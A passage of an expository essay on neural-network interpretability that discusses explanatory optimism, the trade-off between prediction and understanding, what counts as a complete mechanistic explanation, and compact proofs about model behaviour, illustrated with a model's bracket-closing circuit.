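Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture that they think interpretability research depends on, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may take a long time and use notes and other tools. If the principle is true, networks don't rely heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of teaching could get across to a person. A concept that we merely lack a word for, like those that Hewitt and colleagues tried to name, would not be alien.

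They expect such an explanation to be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose that explaining GPT-2 small took 100 pages and that the length grew with the square root of the number of weights. Explaining a model with 10,000 times as many weights would then take 10,000 pages, while listing its weights would take about 2.5 billion. The no-shortcut premise would be false, but the explanation would still be a lot to read.

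Nobody knows whether the principle is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for it, and they invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. The principle as stated doesn't define the class of intelligences or specify which behaviour is important, and safety researchers may consider a rare behaviour the most important.

The principle is inspired by the theory of computation, in which one general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. The hope is that human understanding is universal in a similar way. But a person with a pencil could already simulate GPT-2 small, taking nearly four years per word, and would learn very little about why it produced those words. The analogy is therefore a weak reason for optimism, because a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it.

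### When prediction and understanding come apart

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they use networks to study the brain. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the models that predict brain activity best are becoming less useful for understanding it. One case is the decoding of arm movements from motor cortex neurons, which lets a person control a robotic arm or a cursor.

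For almost three decades, decoders used a simple method from 1986. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its activity follows the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. The decoder draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scales it by the neuron's activity, and adds up the arrows. If four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the intended movement is to the right and 30° above the horizontal, their activities relative to baseline are 0.87, 0.50, −0.87 and −0.50. The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1.00 upwards, which gives the intended direction of 30°.

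Anyone who follows this can see that if the "up" neuron stopped contributing, the estimate would tilt towards the horizontal (the exact angle would be 16°). Chirimuuta follows the philosopher Henk de Regt in taking this kind of insight as the mark of an intelligible theory. For de Regt, scientists must be able to recognise such a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Yet researchers now think the method's assumptions about the neurons are false. Later decoders based on neural networks predict movements more accurately, but nobody can see their consequences in this way.

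Chirimuuta's published version of the argument concludes that models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". Crook and Kästner quote this in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* and disagree. They accept that a complex model may be harder to understand than a simple one. But neuroscientists use models to understand the brain, and they may learn more about it by partly understanding an accurate model than by fully understanding an inaccurate one.

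In their toy example, with numbers filled in, a quantity is the weighted sum of five factors, with weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If each factor is 10, the quantity is 27. One modeller uses a model that adds the first two factors without weights, understands it perfectly, and predicts 20. Another has a model with all five weighted factors but always forgets the last one, and predicts 26. The second modeller predicts much better despite understanding the model incompletely.

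The example shows that the trade-off isn't strict, but it does less to answer the objection about neural networks, because the network is the thing we want to understand and we can't set aside the difficulty of understanding it. The value of partial understanding does carry over. An accurate explanation that fills a library might teach someone who has read a tenth of it more about the network than a wrong explanation that fits on a page. The objection compares how hard it is to understand two descriptions in full, but a reader may need only part of one.

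Crook and Kästner also define "understanding", a word that Guest and colleagues say lacks a definite meaning in this debate. By Crook and Kästner's definition, people understand something to the extent that they can predict roughly what it will do without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene to control it. Someone who has only a language model's weights can change any of them, but doesn't know which change would have a desired effect. They can find out what the model will output by running it, but can't say much about why. By this standard, the list of weights provides rather little understanding, even to the people who built the network.

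### Details that are relevant to a question

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan, whose work Crook and Kästner draw on, give the most direct reply to the completeness premise. Craver and Kaplan defend mechanistic explanations, which describe how a thing's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. Critics had argued that anyone who favours such explanations must think more detail is always better, so that only a description of everything in the mechanism would be complete.

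Craver and Kaplan reply that an explanation is complete when it includes every detail *relevant* to a stated question, which usually asks why one thing happened instead of another. A complete explanation of why a car stopped instead of rolling on includes the brake pads and the pressure in the brake fluid, and adding the radio wouldn't make it more complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

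If this is right, the completeness premise is false as a general claim about explanation. It describes what is needed to answer one question, which is what the network does on every input. Most people ask something narrower, but the answer may still be long. Lindsey and colleagues found that even a single prompt can involve a very large number of relevant features. People also can't always tell in advance which details are relevant, and finding out is often most of the work.

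### Three questions about one network

The language model that OpenAI trained to have very few connections shows how much depends on the question. When it writes computer code, it has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Someone might ask:

- Why did it write two brackets here instead of one?
- Why does it sometimes leave out a bracket after a long list?
- Does it ever write a closing bracket when no list is open?

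The model wrote two brackets here because a small circuit averages a signal for opening brackets and writes two if the average is high enough. A researcher can check that other parts of the model are irrelevant by changing them and seeing whether the output stays the same. This is fairly quick because there is only one input to consider.

Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.1. With two opening brackets in 8 words and symbols, the average is 0.25, and the model correctly writes two. With two in 40, the average is 0.05, and it writes only one. The model leaves out a bracket after long lists because it averages the signal instead of counting the opening brackets. This explanation is shorter than the circuit, even though it covers far more inputs. So explaining what a model does on many inputs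 doesn't always take longer than explaining what it does on one.

A single example can show that the model sometimes writes a closing bracket when no list is open. To show that it never does, a researcher has to consider every part of the model, because any part might raise the score of a closing bracket on some strange text that nobody has tried. Testing a part on a few inputs isn't enough to rule it out. For this question, Craver and Kaplan's standard therefore requires something about every part of the network, which is much of what the completeness premise required.

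Proving that a model never makes a particular mistake doesn't require knowing everything about every part. Suppose the mistake is writing a closing bracket when no list is open, and the model writes one only if the bracket's score is above zero. When no list is open, the bracket circuit always lowers that score by at least 6. The model also has 1,000 other parts whose effects on the score add up. If the researcher can prove that none of them ever raises the score by more than 0.005, together they can raise it by at most 5, so the model never makes the mistake. The proof needs one number for each of these parts, and the researcher doesn't have to know what any of them does.

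If the best limit the researcher can prove is 0.01 per part, the total could reach 10, and the question stays open. Knowing what the parts do can then help. For example, 500 of them might be active only inside quotation marks and the other 500 only outside. Because the two groups never act together, the total is again at most 5, and this short, partial explanation lets the researcher complete the proof without a much longer search.

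This suggests that a question about every input again requires us to cover the whole network, but not to explain all of it in detail. GPT-2 small has 36,864 hidden units. One number for each would fill about 74 pages, compared with 248,000 pages for the weights, though a real proof would also have to deal with attention. Looking inside the network also helps because its parts are few enough to go through one at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that explanations based only on behaviour can't deal with every input separately, because there are too many.

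Researchers have begun to build proofs of this kind, called compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how they judge an explanation by the proof it makes possible. A good explanation leads to a guarantee that is close to the network's true performance and takes little computation to check. The crudest proof runs the network on every input. This gives a perfect guarantee and is easy for the addition network, which has 12,769 sums to check, but impossible for a language model.

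Nobody yet knows how to make compact proofs give useful guarantees for much larger models. One difficulty is that small overestimates can multiply from layer to layer. If the limit a researcher can prove is twice the true limit at each of 12 layers, the final limit is 2¹² = 4,096 times too high. A part that can raise a score by at most 0.001 might then seem able to raise it by about 4. To prove a tighter limit, the researcher has to learn more about how the layers work together, which makes the explanation longer. How much longer it would have to be for a large language model is unknown, so a useful guarantee might need almost as much detail as the completeness demand requires.

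An easier way to fix the bracket mistake is to write a short program that deletes any closing bracket without a partner from the model's output. The model might still make the mistake, but users would never see it, and nobody would have to explain anything about the network. This works because a few lines of code can recognise an unmatched bracket, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every deceptive answer, which is why safety researchers want to look inside the network.
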